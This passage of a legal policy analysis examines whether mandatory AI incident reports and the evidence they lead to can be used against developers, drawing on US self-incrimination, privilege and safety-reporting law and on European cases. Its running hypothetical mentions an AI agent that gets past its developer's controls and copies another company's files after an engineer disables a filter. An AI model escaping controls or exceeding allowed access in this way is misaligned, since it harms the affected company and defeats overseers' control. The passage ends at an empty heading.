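The four dissenters would have let the government give people like Braswell narrow immunity for the act of handing over documents. The majority replied that the burden of proof under *Kastigar* could still prevent prosecutors from using evidence they had obtained properly.

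### The driver who didn't stop

*California v. Byers* is the closest American precedent for an individual who must report an accident. In August 1966 Byers overtook another car, allegedly without leaving a safe distance, and had an accident that damaged property. California law required him to stop and give the property's owner his name and address. Prosecutors charged him with the unsafe pass and with failing to stop, which carried up to six months in prison.

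Byers argued that stopping would have incriminated him. The California Supreme Court agreed that this risk was real, but it didn't want drivers to flee accidents. It therefore upheld the duty to stop but barred prosecutors from using the information a driver disclosed, or its "fruits", in a criminal case about the accident. Prosecutors would also have to prove that their evidence didn't come from the disclosure. The court created this protection, called derivative-use immunity, without any wording in the statute. It thought punishing Byers would be unfair because he couldn't have known about the protection when he drove away.

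In *California v. Byers* (1971), the U.S. Supreme Court set that judgment aside, again by five votes to four, and held that the Constitution didn't require the restriction. Four of the five justices in the majority thought the risk of incrimination was too small to require it, because the law applied to millions of drivers, driving is lawful, and most accidents don't lead to criminal liability. They also thought giving a name and address wasn't testimony in the constitutional sense.

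Justice John Harlan supplied the fifth vote for different reasons. He accepted that Byers faced a real risk, which makes his opinion more useful for AI incidents, where the risk may be obvious. He asked whether the government had a purpose other than prosecution, whether it needed people to report themselves, and what it made them disclose. California wanted drivers to pay for the damage they caused, it couldn't easily identify them otherwise, and it asked them for very little information. The state still had to investigate whether Byers had driven illegally.

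Harlan also didn't want to require derivative-use immunity because, with that immunity, California could prosecute a driver who had stopped only by proving that it could have identified him among the general public if he hadn't. He doubted that prosecutors could prove this in most cases, and he pointed out that they would lose the cases in which dangerous driving had caused an accident. A regulator that first hears of an AI incident from the developer would have a similar problem.

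An individual developer might still argue that an AI incident report differs from a driver's duty to give a name and address. Harlan warned that a state could turn a neutral reporting duty into a confession by demanding enough detail, and H.R. 9477 would require a far more revealing account of causes and failed safeguards. The frontier laws mostly cover companies, so this argument may rarely matter, but it would if a legislature extended the duty to independent researchers.

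Even then, the individual would probably still have to file a report. In *United States v. Sullivan* (1927), a bootlegger had filed no tax return because it would have revealed illegal income. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction and suggested that he should have filed the return and objected to particular questions. A researcher might similarly have to report the date and the model, and claim the privilege when asked who disabled the filter.

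### Gamblers and gun owners

Reporting duties did violate the privilege in three cases that the Supreme Court decided on the same day in January 1968. *Marchetti* and *Grosso* concerned federal taxes on gambling, which was illegal in almost every state. Marchetti had to register as a gambler and pay an occupational tax. Federal tax offices kept a public list of those who paid, and gave certified copies to state prosecutors who asked. *Haynes v. United States* concerned a man charged with possessing a firearm he had not registered, under a law aimed at weapons used mainly by criminals.

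The U.S. Supreme Court held that the privilege against self-incrimination was a complete defence for all three men. In *Marchetti v. United States*, it found that every part of the registration process would have incriminated Marchetti. The government proposed a compromise like the one in *Byers*, in which the Court would uphold the duty to register but forbid prosecutors to use the information. The justices found this attractive in principle but refused, because Congress had plainly wanted prosecutors to have the information and the restriction would have forced states to prove that their evidence was not derived from it. In the Court's view, only Congress could decide whether the tax justified that burden.

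AI incident reporting looks more like *Byers* than *Marchetti*. Frontier developers are a small group, but training a model is legal, and an agent can escape without anybody committing a crime. A law would be closer to *Marchetti* if it required reports only from individuals who had knowingly let an agent break into a computer, because those people would probably have committed an offence.

*Haynes* had made the firearms law "virtually unenforceable", according to *National Firearms Act*, a history by ATF, the federal firearms agency. Congress responded by removing the duty to register a gun that someone already possessed unregistered. In the U.S. Code section titled *Restrictive use of information*, it also prohibited using required filings "directly or indirectly, as evidence" against the person who made them. The protection covers only natural persons, and only offences committed before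 or at the time of filing.

The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of wagering tax information* bars officials who receive gambling tax information for tax enforcement from passing it on for other purposes. A legislature that didn't want to bar evidence derived from AI incident reports could similarly keep the reports from prosecutors. SB 53, by contrast, lets California's attorney general share them with other agencies.

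### Records the law makes people keep

Individuals have much less protection for business records that the law requires them to keep. In *Shapiro v. United States* (1948), wartime price controls required a fruit and produce wholesaler to keep his sales records. When the government demanded them, he handed them over but claimed the privilege against self-incrimination. The Supreme Court held that the privilege didn't cover these records, so prosecutors could use them to convict him.

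In *Marchetti*, the U.S. Supreme Court identified three elements of this required-records rule: the person customarily keeps records of that kind, the records have some public character, and the government wants them mainly for regulation rather than to catch a group it already suspects of crime. It makes no real difference whether the person keeps the records for inspection or has to file them regularly.

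If a statute required AI developers to keep network logs, the rule would probably cover an individual's logs, since people who run servers normally keep them anyway. A new written explanation of an incident fits less well. Marchetti had to supply information unrelated to any records he kept, and the Court compared that to a demand for oral testimony. So an individual developer would have a much stronger claim to withhold the narrative in a report than to withhold the evidence it pointed to. A company has no privilege over either, so the rule matters only to individuals.

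### Congress can still choose to protect companies

A statute can give a company more protection than the Constitution does. In May 1970, about 150 barrels of oil spilled into a creek from a Mobil plant near Vanderbilt, Texas. Federal law required the "person in charge" to report the spill immediately, so an employee told the Coast Guard, which hadn't known about it. The government then prosecuted Mobil using only evidence it had found by following up that report.

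The statute barred using the notice, or "information obtained by the exploitation of such notification", in a criminal case against the person who gave the notice. The government argued that this immunity existed to satisfy the Fifth Amendment, so it couldn't protect a corporation. In *United States v. Mobil Oil Corporation* (1972), the Fifth Circuit disagreed and reversed the conviction. The statute defined "person" to include corporations, and immunity gave companies a reason to report spills that nobody else might notice.

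Congress later narrowed the immunity. The U.S. Code's *Oil and hazardous substance liability* now protects only a "natural person" and no longer mentions information obtained by exploiting the notice. A company in Mobil's position would have no immunity under this provision, even for the notice itself. The maximum prison sentence for failing to report has risen from one year to five. A similar rule in the U.S. Code's *Requirement to notify Coast Guard of release of objects*, which covers objects that obstruct navigable waters, also protects only individuals.

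| Compulsory report | Who gets protection in criminal cases | Does the text cover evidence found through the report? |
|---|---|---|
| Oil spill, under the law applied to Mobil | Anyone in charge, including a company | Yes |
| Oil spill, under the current text | Individuals | No |
| Firearms filing | Individuals | Yes, if "indirectly" includes leads |
| Object obstructing navigable waters | Individuals | No |

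For a corporate developer, protection for derivative evidence is therefore a legislative choice. California could add it to SB 53 or leave it out without violating the company's Fifth Amendment rights. The history of the oil-spill law suggests that a developer shouldn't assume a court will read corporate protection into a vague clause. Mobil won because Congress had defined "person" and had expressly addressed information obtained by exploiting the notice. H.R. 9477 clearly covers companies, since it names the developer, but it is unclear whether it covers evidence derived from a report.

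### Compelled answers in Europe

European courts also treat individuals and companies differently, but they draw the line in a different place. Ernest Saunders was chief executive of the drinks company Guinness during a takeover battle in 1986. Government inspectors questioned him about an unlawful scheme to support Guinness's share price, and he could have gone to prison for refusing to answer. Prosecutors later read parts of the transcripts to the jury that convicted him.

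In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights held that using Saunders's compelled answers at his criminal trial made the trial unfair. It didn't object to the compulsory interviews themselves. It added that the right not to incriminate oneself doesn't cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will, such as a blood sample or documents seized under a warrant. Network logs and the engineer's message would fall into that category.

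The judgment didn't decide whether prosecutors could follow leads from compelled answers. Parliament responded by restricting only the direct use of such answers under many statutes, which is why the traders in *Allen* had so little protection under British law.

For companies, the main EU case is *Orkem v. Commission* (1989). The European Commission was investigating a suspected plastics cartel and ordered Orkem, a chemicals company, to answer questions. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company must supply facts and documents even if they help to prove that it broke competition law. But the Commission can't make a company give answers that amount to admitting an infringement, because the Commission must prove the infringement itself. The court struck down questions about the purpose of certain price measures but upheld the purely factual ones.

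If the same principle applies under the AI Act, which seems likely, the AI Office could ask a developer when the filter went off and who had access to it. It couldn't demand that the developer concede its cybersecurity was legally inadequate. A root cause analysis could come close to such an admission, but a careful developer can usually describe a technical failure without calling it a violation. *Orkem* limits what the Commission can demand but doesn't restrict how the Commission uses the facts it receives, including as leads.

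Individuals have a wider right to silence than companies, as the Court of Justice explained in *DB v. Consob* (2021). Consob, Italy's securities regulator, had fined a man for insider dealing and imposed a separate €50,000 penalty for refusing to answer its questions. The court held that EU law lets a person refuse if the answers might expose them to criminal liability or to an administrative penalty that is criminal in nature. The right covers questions of fact, so Consob couldn't rely on *Orkem*. It doesn't excuse some kinds of obstruction, such as refusing to attend a hearing.

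The engineer could therefore decline to tell a regulator that he had switched off the filter if the answer might lead to punishment of that kind. His employer would still have to report that someone had switched it off.

### Germany's consent rule

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that controls personal data must normally notify the authorities of a breach within 72 hours, and may have to tell the people affected. Section 42(4) of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act requires the notifier's consent before a notification can be used in criminal proceedings against the notifier or the notifier's close relatives. Section 43(4) applies the same rule to proceedings for administrative fines.

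German legislators wanted to reconcile the compulsory notification with the constitutional principle that nobody has to incriminate themselves. A business owner who could go to prison over a breach shouldn't have to choose between reporting it and committing a further offence by staying silent.

The dispute over derivative evidence is partly about the verb in the act, which says that nobody may "use" (*verwenden*) the notification. That verb is broader than *verwerten*, the usual term for relying on something as evidence. German insolvency law also uses *verwenden* for the answers that a bankrupt person must give, and its drafters chose the word so that prosecutors couldn't start an investigation from those answers. Lawyers who favour a wide reading say that the data protection rule should work the same way.

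Their opponents reply that the act protects "a notification" but does not mention evidence found because of it. German courts are also generally reluctant to exclude evidence merely because it was found through other evidence that they can't use. On this view, an authority could read the notification, inspect the company's servers using its ordinary powers, and impose a fine based on what it found there.

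It is also disputed whether section 43(4) protects companies. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court held in 1997 that legal persons can't claim the privilege against self-incrimination, because it rests on human dignity. If that privilege is the only reason for the rule, the rule doesn't need to cover companies. But the GDPR places the duty to notify on whoever controls the data, which is usually an organisation, and the German text makes no exception for companies. If companies were excluded, the rule on fines would rarely apply.

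EU law complicates the wide reading. When authorities set a fine, the GDPR requires them to consider whether the company reported the infringement itself, which implies that they can fine a company that reported. The GDPR also requires procedural safeguards, which gives Germany some room to restrict evidence. But a rule that let companies escape fines by notifying could undermine the GDPR's penalties.

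A 2018 case shows how hard the rule can be to test. Knuddels, a German chat platform, notified the data protection authority in Baden-Württemberg that hackers had stolen users' passwords. Knuddels had stored the passwords in plain text, and the authority fined it €20,000. Because the attackers had put stolen data online, the authority arguably had evidence of the breach that didn't come from the notification. The fine therefore doesn't establish that the authority could have relied on the notification alone.

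The consent rule would probably not help the developer in the running example. If the copied files contained personal data, the company that lost them would normally have the duty to notify and would get the protection. The engineer wouldn't be covered either, since he is neither the notifying party nor its relative. German legislation to implement the AI Act and the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law, doesn't appear to contain an equivalent rule for incident reports. A German rule for AI reports would help a frontier developer only to a limited extent, because the Commission enforces the general-purpose model rules under EU law.

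### What NIS2 promises

The NIS2 directive requires many organisations in sectors such as energy, banking and cloud computing to report significant cybersecurity incidents. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. Article 23 provides that "the mere act of notification shall not subject the notifying entity to increased liability".

This protects little more than the act of reporting. An authority can't treat a company as more culpable because it filed a report, but it can still penalise the security failure the report describes. The clause doesn't mention evidence, so it gives neither use immunity nor derivative-use immunity. If a developer that also ran a covered cloud service reported a disabled filter, the authority could ask for the logs and rely on them. Reporting would make the developer's liability much easier to prove, without increasing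 it.

Under a separate rule in Article 30 of the directive, a voluntary report can't lead to obligations that the organisation wouldn't have had if it had stayed silent, but the article expressly leaves authorities free to investigate and prosecute crimes. A prosecutor who learned about the engineer from a voluntary report could still prosecute him.

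## Why does privilege cover a report but not the facts in it?

Courts recognise privilege so that people will talk candidly to their lawyers. That requires protecting the conversation but not the facts discussed in it, which exist whether or not anyone calls a lawyer. If privilege covered facts as well, a developer could avoid disclosing its network logs by emailing them to its lawyers.

American courts therefore let an opponent prove the same facts from other sources. They also usually admit evidence that investigators found through privileged material. This makes privilege a poor substitute for derivative-use immunity, although a developer can claim privilege under existing law.

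### What Upjohn protects

In 1976 accountants discovered that a foreign subsidiary of Upjohn, a drug company, had made payments to foreign officials. Upjohn's general counsel sent questionnaires to managers abroad and interviewed many of them. The company voluntarily reported some of the payments to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and gave a copy of the report to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). The IRS then demanded the questionnaires and the interview notes.

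In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the U.S. Supreme Court held that privilege protected employees' communications with the company's lawyers. A lower court had limited the privilege to senior managers, but junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs. The IRS could still question employees about the payments under investigation, and its agents had already interviewed about 25 employees. An employee couldn't refuse to disclose a fact just because he had also told it to the lawyer.

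If the developer's lawyer interviews the engineer in the running example, a plaintiff can't ask what he told the lawyer but can ask whether he switched off the filter. The message to his colleague isn't privileged, because neither of them was seeking legal advice. Under *Fisher v. United States* (1976), sending an existing document to a lawyer doesn't give it protection it lacked before.

Litigants sometimes read the distinction between communications and facts too broadly. McGuireWoods' *Upjohn's Potentially Ambiguous Statement Leads Another Litigant Astray* (2025) describes a former deputy sheriff in Colorado who claimed that her employer had failed to accommodate her hearing disability. She cited *Upjohn* in seeking the notes of the county's lawyer, who had investigated her claim. McGuireWoods considers this a misreading of the case. A lawyer's notes may contain many facts, but an opponent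 has to get those facts from the people who know them.

When a company's lawyer interviews an engineer, the privilege belongs to the company. The company could give the lawyer's notes to prosecutors to earn credit for cooperating, and the engineer generally couldn't stop it.

A related protection, called work product, covers material that a party or its representatives prepare because they expect litigation. It can cover a consultant's analysis as well as a lawyer's notes. It is easier to overcome than privilege, because an opponent can obtain factual work product by showing that they substantially need it and can't reasonably get the equivalent elsewhere. For example, if the developer had overwritten its network logs, a plaintiff might obtain a consultant's technical summary of them. Courts protect a lawyer's opinions and strategy much more strongly.

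### Would the company have written the report anyway?

Companies that suffer a data breach often have a law firm hire the technical investigators, hoping this will make the investigators' report privileged. Three federal courts ordered companies to hand over such reports.

Capital One, a bank, discovered in July 2019 that a hacker had taken data on about 100 million Americans. Its lawyers hired Mandiant, a cybersecurity firm, to investigate. But the bank already had a contract with Mandiant for much the same work, and it initially paid for the investigation from a business budget. It later shared Mandiant's report with about 50 employees, four regulators and its accountants. In 2020 a federal court in Virginia found that the bank would have commissioned a similar report even without the prospect of a lawsuit, so the report wasn't work product.

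The law firm Clark Hill made a more careful argument when a Chinese dissident sued it after hackers took his confidential information from its systems. The firm said it had run two investigations, one by its usual security contractor to restore the business and another, through outside lawyers, to prepare for litigation. In 2021 a federal judge in Washington ordered the firm to produce the report from the second investigation. The judge found little evidence that the first had produced any findings, and the report appeared to be the only full account of the breach. It also included security recommendations, and the firm had shared it with IT staff and the FBI.

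Rutter's, a convenience store chain, lost a similar dispute in Pennsylvania the same year. Its lawyers had hired Kroll, an investigations firm, to find out whether attackers had compromised customers' card data and how extensive the damage was. A company witness said he hadn't been expecting lawsuits when the work began. The judge reasoned that Rutter's couldn't have expected litigation over a breach before it knew about one. He also rejected attorney-client privilege because Kroll's report contained technical facts, not legal advice.

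Companies sometimes win these disputes. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target had one team from Verizon investigate for the payment-card networks and another team help its lawyers. A Minnesota federal court protected most of the second team's work in 2015, partly because the plaintiffs could learn how the breach happened from the first team's investigation.

An AI laboratory would probably lose a dispute over whether its main incident review is privileged, even if the review had a lawyer's name on the cover. The laboratory has to find out how an agent got past its controls before it can safely restart the training run, so it would need the review even if nobody sued. The October federal practices and the EU's Code of Practice also call for such reviews, which makes it harder to argue that the laboratory wrote one because of litigation.

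The laboratory could run two reviews, as Target did. Engineers would write the ordinary one, which a plaintiff could probably obtain, and lawyers would commission a separate assessment of the company's legal exposure. This would protect the legal advice, but the engineers' review would still record that the filter was disabled.

Another option is to write less down. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, interviewed people who work on cyber incidents and found that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing reports or sharing recommendations. If an AI laboratory did the same, the engineers responsible for the next training run might never learn what went wrong in the last one.

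### Sending the report to a regulator

Under ordinary rules, the two-page report the developer files isn't protected by attorney-client privilege, because the developer wrote it for an outsider. An earlier draft that the developer sent to a lawyer for advice may be privileged. The lawyer's analysis of the incident may be privileged too, if the developer keeps it confidential.

If the developer attaches that analysis to its report to show cooperation, it would usually waive privilege over the analysis, and the company whose files the agent copied could demand a copy. The developer might want to waive privilege for the regulator and keep it against everyone else, which lawyers call selective waiver. In 1978 the Eighth Circuit allowed this in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith*, where a company had given the SEC its lawyers' report on possible bribery. The court feared that companies would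 otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate them.

Most other federal appeals courts have rejected selective waiver. Qwest, a telephone company, gave the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of protected material under confidentiality agreements. When investors sued, Qwest argued that it could still withhold those pages. The Tenth Circuit disagreed in 2006. It reasoned that privilege exists to encourage clients to speak to lawyers, while Qwest wanted to use it to encourage companies to speak to the government. The court also doubted that companies needed this incentive, since Qwest had cooperated even though most courts had already rejected its position.

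That last argument is weaker for AI incidents. Qwest was already under investigation and had a lot to gain from cooperating, whereas a developer with an undetected near miss can keep quiet.

Work-product protection survives some disclosures that would waive attorney-client privilege, because a party generally loses it only by giving the material to an adversary or making it much easier for an adversary to obtain. This seldom helps a developer that gives material to a regulator investigating it, since courts usually treat that regulator as an adversary.

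Federal Rule of Evidence 502, which Congress enacted in 2008, limits how much privilege a developer loses by disclosing material to a federal agency. If the developer deliberately hands over one privileged memo, it must also produce other privileged documents on the same subject only if fairness requires considering them together. The memo itself loses its protection, because the drafters considered but left out selective waiver, which would have let the developer share the memo with the agency and still withhold it from others.

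A legislature can prevent this waiver with one sentence. Under a federal banking statute, a bank that gives privileged material to its supervisors doesn't waive privilege against anyone else. The 2015 cybersecurity information-sharing law and CIRCIA also preserve privilege. These provisions stop a plaintiff from treating the disclosure as a waiver, but they don't by themselves stop the agency from reading the memo and following its leads.

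The argument for waiver is also weaker when the law compels disclosure. *Admissibility of Fruits of Breached Evidentiary Privileges* (Mosteller, 2003) notes that compelled disclosures generally don't waive a privilege. It proposes that privilege apply even when the law requires a report, unless the reporting law expressly overrides it. For AI incidents, this would let a developer report that the filter was off without revealing whether its lawyer thought this was negligent, but the developer couldn't leave that fact out of the report because it came from the lawyer.

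### The patient safety privilege

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 gives hospitals a privilege for reporting mistakes. A hospital can send information about errors to a patient safety organisation, an independent body that analyses reports and advises hospitals on how to prevent further harm. The act protects "patient safety work product", which includes reports and root cause analyses that a hospital develops for such an organisation and sends to it. It also protects the hospital's deliberations within its reporting system.

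Suppose a nurse gives a patient ten times the correct dose of a drug. The hospital investigates and tells its patient safety organisation that two vials had nearly identical labels. The patient's lawyer generally can't obtain that analysis or use it in court. The lawyer can question the nurse and obtain the medical record showing the dose, because the act's privilege doesn't cover medical records, billing information or other original records. Sending a copy of the medical record to the organisation doesn't make the original privileged.

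The patient safety privilege is harder to lose than attorney-client privilege. The material usually stays privileged even after someone discloses it, and the government can fine a person who knowingly or recklessly breaches its confidentiality. A narrow exception allows disclosure in criminal cases if a judge inspects the material privately and finds, among other things, that the evidence isn't reasonably available elsewhere.

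The hardest cases involve documents that serve two purposes. A state may require a hospital to record serious errors, and the hospital may put the same record into its patient safety system. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), the Kentucky Supreme Court held that the federal privilege didn't cover information that state law required in an incident report. Two years later, in *Baptist Health Richmond v. Clouse*, the court held that material in a hospital's patient safety system could stay privileged if the hospital met its state duties in some other way. If the hospital didn't, a judge could inspect the protected material and extract the information that the state required.

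Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of adverse medical incidents. In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the Florida Supreme Court held that the federal act didn't shield incident reports that state law required the hospital to create or maintain. The year before, the federal health department had similarly said in guidance that hospitals couldn't use the privilege to avoid their external reporting duties.

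In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit read the privilege more broadly in *In re BayCare Medical Group*. A trial judge had refused to protect certain quality-review documents because BayCare, a hospital company, hadn't created them solely for a patient safety organisation. The appeals court held that the act contains no "sole purpose" requirement, so information could be privileged even if the company also used it for other things.

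H.R. 9477 contains such a requirement, so *BayCare* wouldn't help a developer under that bill. If Congress wanted to protect useful safety reviews, it could adopt the patient safety definition, which covers material developed for reporting without requiring that to be its only purpose. It would also need to copy the exclusion for original records, or developers would have a strong incentive to route damaging logs through their reporting systems.

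### The sheriff's copy

Ignacio Guillen's wife died in a car accident at an intersection in Pierce County, Washington, in July 1996. The county had already asked for federal money to make the intersection safer and received it about three weeks after she died. Guillen wanted records of earlier accidents there to show that the county had known about the danger.

Under a federal statute, information "compiled or collected" to identify dangerous roads for a funding programme could not be used in lawsuits. Congress had feared that local governments would avoid studying their roads carefully if injured drivers could use the studies against them. A county argued that the statute protected every accident report its public works department had gathered, including reports the sheriff's officers had written for other reasons.

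In *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003), the Supreme Court unanimously chose a narrower reading. The public works department could withhold the reports it had collected for the funding programme. But a plaintiff could get the same reports from the sheriff if the sheriff had collected and held them for law enforcement. The Court thought Congress wanted plaintiffs to be no worse off than if the funding programme had never existed.

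An AI reporting law with similar wording might protect a file of network logs that a developer's safety team compiled for a regulator, while leaving the victim's own logs open to discovery. The outcome is less certain for the original logs kept by the developer's operations team, because in *Guillen* the two sets of records were held by different agencies. But the Court's reasoning suggests that these logs would also be open to discovery, since the developer kept them for ordinary business reasons.

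*Guillen* doesn't bar derivative use. The Court's test depends on why each agency collected a document, not on how the plaintiff learned that the sheriff had a copy. A plaintiff who read a leaked public works file could apparently ask the sheriff for the reports listed in it.

### Candid self-criticism

A developer might also claim a general privilege for honest internal criticism, sometimes called the self-critical analysis privilege. In *Bredice v. Doctors Hospital* (1970), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. protected minutes of meetings where hospital staff reviewed patients' treatment, because doctors might not criticise each other openly if patients could later read what they said. Some trial courts extended this protection to other organisations.

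Few federal appeals courts have been receptive. In *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), an injured seaman wanted records of a ship's safety meetings. The Ninth Circuit refused to protect these routine reviews because, it said, companies already have good reasons to look for hazards, including avoiding injuries and lawsuits. In 2000 the Fifth Circuit rejected a similar privilege claim over an investigation into an explosion at a Kaiser Aluminum plant.

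Federal courts can create new privileges but do so cautiously. In a case about the psychotherapist privilege, the Fifth Circuit repeated the Supreme Court's warning that privileges "are not lightly created nor expansively construed". Congress has also protected hospitals and road-safety studies by statute, and a judge could infer that it would have protected AI developers too if it had wanted to. Developers therefore can't safely assume that this doctrine will protect their candid reviews.

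### Can investigators use what a privileged document leads them to?

Suppose the developer accidentally attaches its lawyer's memo to the incident report, and the memo quotes the engineer's message. If a court decides that this mistake didn't waive privilege, the regulator can't put the memo in evidence. The regulator can probably still ask for the original message and use it.

Mosteller found that courts almost always allow derivative use of information that investigators learned through a breach of an ordinary evidentiary privilege. In one case he discusses, *Nickel v. Hannigan* (1996), a man told his former lawyer that he had killed a woman and described where he had buried her. The lawyer called the police, who hadn't known about the crime, and the man later confessed to them. The Tenth Circuit held that the confession was admissible even if it resulted from the lawyer's breach of privilege.

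A Pennsylvania court reached the same result in a case where the report was made by mistake. A woman told her psychiatrist that she had killed her infant son. The psychiatrist wrongly believed that the child-abuse law required him to report this. His disclosure led a state trooper to question her, and she confessed. The court accepted that the trooper would never have questioned her without the disclosure, but it upheld her conviction.

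Courts often explain these decisions by saying that a privilege only controls what someone must reveal, or what a party can introduce, in legal proceedings. A lawyer who tells the police what a client said may breach a professional duty, but on this view nobody violates the privilege until a party offers the client's words in court. The explanation is somewhat artificial, since few people would confide in a lawyer who could repeat everything to the police and had to stay silent only at trial.

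Mosteller also finds more practical reasons. The police in many of these cases had done nothing wrong, and judges didn't want the public to lose a prosecution because a private person had broken a confidence. Prosecutors choose when to grant formal immunity, so they can prepare for *Kastigar*'s burden of tracing evidence, but they can't prepare for a leak they don't know about.

The best-known statement of the rule is a footnote in *United States v. Marashi* (1990), where the Ninth Circuit wrote that no court had ever applied a derivative-evidence rule to an evidentiary privilege. The court didn't need to decide the point, because it had already found that the marital privilege didn't cover the ex-wife's testimony. Mosteller calls this statement slightly overstated. For example, a military appeals court had excluded derivative evidence under its own unusual precedents.

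The Fourth Circuit did have to decide the point in *United States v. Squillacote* (2000). FBI agents had a lawful surveillance order against Theresa Squillacote and her husband, Kurt Stand, whom they suspected of spying for East Germany. The agents recorded calls with Squillacote's psychotherapists and listened to two before a supervisor told them to stop. The couple argued that the FBI had used those conversations to design the undercover operation that led to their arrest, and they asked for a *Kastigar* hearing.

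The court agreed that the conversations were privileged but refused the hearing. It reasoned that *Kastigar* applies when the government makes a witness speak despite a claim of privilege, and nobody had forced Squillacote to speak to her therapist. The court also declined to exclude derivative evidence because the psychotherapist privilege doesn't come from the Constitution.

Squillacote and Stand asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling and argued in their *Reply Brief for Petitioners* (2001) that lower courts disagreed about derivative use. The Justice Department opposed review, and the Court declined to hear the case.

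In *United States v. Warshak* (2010), a Sixth Circuit fraud case against the owner of an herbal supplement company, investigators also obtained privileged documents, using a subpoena, a court order and a search warrant. The Sixth Circuit had hinted in an earlier opinion that leaked privileged material might require a hearing like the one in *Kastigar*. In *Warshak* it rejected that idea except where the government had compelled testimony. It found no sign that prosecutors had used the privileged communications directly, and held that evidence derived from a breach of attorney-client privilege was admissible.

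In *Squillacote*, the Fourth Circuit said that protection like *Kastigar*'s might still be necessary if the government forced someone to testify over a non-constitutional privilege. For example, prosecutors who want a husband to testify before a grand jury may have to promise not to use his evidence, directly or indirectly, against his wife. A developer could make a similar argument if a regulator required it to reveal its lawyer's advice in a report. Its argument would be much weaker if the regulator demanded only facts, because those weren't privileged.

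### When the government or an opponent goes looking

Whether the facts are protected can depend on whether the government invaded a relationship that the Constitution protects. Courts first decide whether an intrusion was constitutional or non-constitutional and then choose a remedy, according to a Federal Bar Association article (2017). The client generally must prove that the intrusion happened.

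The Ninth Circuit's *United States of America v. William Dennis Danielson* (2003) involved an Oregon hunting guide charged with selling illegally killed deer. After Danielson had been charged and had a lawyer, one of his tenants offered to help the police, who agreed to pay some of the tenant's expenses, including rent. The tenant recorded Danielson explaining what he planned to say at trial. The prosecutor said he had told the tenant not to seek out defence strategy. The prosecutor received full transcripts but said he had filed them in a drawer and read only the parts about possible new crimes.

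The Ninth Circuit held that the government had deliberately obtained privileged information about the defence. The Sixth Amendment, which guarantees the right to a lawyer in a criminal case, therefore required prosecutors to prove that they hadn't used that information. Borrowing from *Kastigar*, the court called this a "heavy burden" and sent the case back for a hearing. Prosecutors could also have used the recordings to plan their questions or choose their witnesses, so it wasn't enough that the jury had heard little of them.

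According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2020), a defendant must first prove that the government deliberately intruded on the defence's trial strategy. Prosecutors must then prove that they didn't use what they learned. If the government obtained evidence incidentally, the defendant must show harm.

Few developers reporting an incident could use this rule, because the Sixth Amendment right begins only after formal charges and developers usually file incident reports long before anyone decides whether to bring them. To challenge government conduct before charges, a defendant would have to show that it was outrageous enough to violate due process. Mosteller thinks courts should be more willing to find such violations, and he calls the result in *Squillacote* "unacceptable" because government agents themselves had listened to the calls.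 But even he opposes a general rule against derivative evidence.

Judges in civil cases sometimes provide more protection, mainly to punish unfair tactics. During litigation over an explosion at a Shell refinery, the plaintiffs' lawyers obtained company documents from a Shell employee instead of asking for them through discovery. In 1992 a federal court ordered the lawyers to return the documents and not to use any information in them. In another case, a bankruptcy trustee copied privileged documents received by mistake and used them to write his complaint. The judge barred him from using the documents directly or indirectly.

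A developer could ask for a similar order if a plaintiff's lawyer persuaded an employee to hand over the legal team's assessment of the incident. The developer would have little basis for that order if it had voluntarily sent the assessment to a regulator and the plaintiff had obtained it lawfully.

### Privilege and immunity compared

Privilege works mainly by keeping a communication secret, so investigators never get a lead from it. Immunity applies after the government has heard what someone knows. A developer that files an incident report has given up most of the secrecy that privilege depends on, and the recipient can follow any leads in the report unless a statute limits what it can do.

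| | Attorney-client privilege | Bare use immunity | Derivative-use immunity under section 6002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it withhold? | The communication, but not the facts in it | The statement, as evidence against the reporter | The statement and anything found because of it |
| Whom does it bind? | Courts and anyone who uses legal process to demand evidence | Whoever the statute or agreement names | Prosecutors in criminal cases against the witness |
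| Does it cover leads? | Rarely, and usually only after deliberate misconduct or a constitutional violation | No | Yes |
| How can someone lose it? | By disclosing the communication voluntarily, or by seeking advice to commit a crime or fraud | By breaking its conditions | Publicity doesn't end it, but it doesn't cover perjury or false statements |

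## How do aviation and other safety-reporting rules treat derived information?

An American aviation regulation expressly bars the regulator from using information derived from safety reports that people send to NASA, which removes their names before passing anything on. Other aviation rules let the regulator follow leads from reports in some cases. The rules for railways and medical devices keep certain reports out of lawsuits but still allow the facts to be proved. Aviation is the model people most often propose for AI, so it matters which of its rules they want to copy.

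### How NASA handles a report

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American civil aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in April 1975. By August it had arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because it expected to learn more if reporters could stay anonymous. NASA's part of the programme, the Aviation Safety Reporting System, is open to anyone, including pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics.

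Suppose a pilot misreads a chart and briefly flies into restricted airspace. She describes the mistake on a NASA form, which has a strip for her name and contact details. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out what NASA does with it:

1. NASA checks whether the report describes a crime or an accident. It sends reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA. Reports of accidents go to the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates them. NASA leaves the names in both.
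2. If anything in another report is unclear, NASA can use the strip to contact the pilot.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it to her as a receipt, without keeping a copy.
4. It deletes everything that could identify her or anyone she named.
5. NASA tells the FAA about urgent hazards, after removing identities, and publishes findings from the reports.

Fewer than 20% of reports enter the system's database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*. The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the reports and says nobody has breached their confidentiality while NASA has run the system.

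### A limit on evidence and a waiver of punishment

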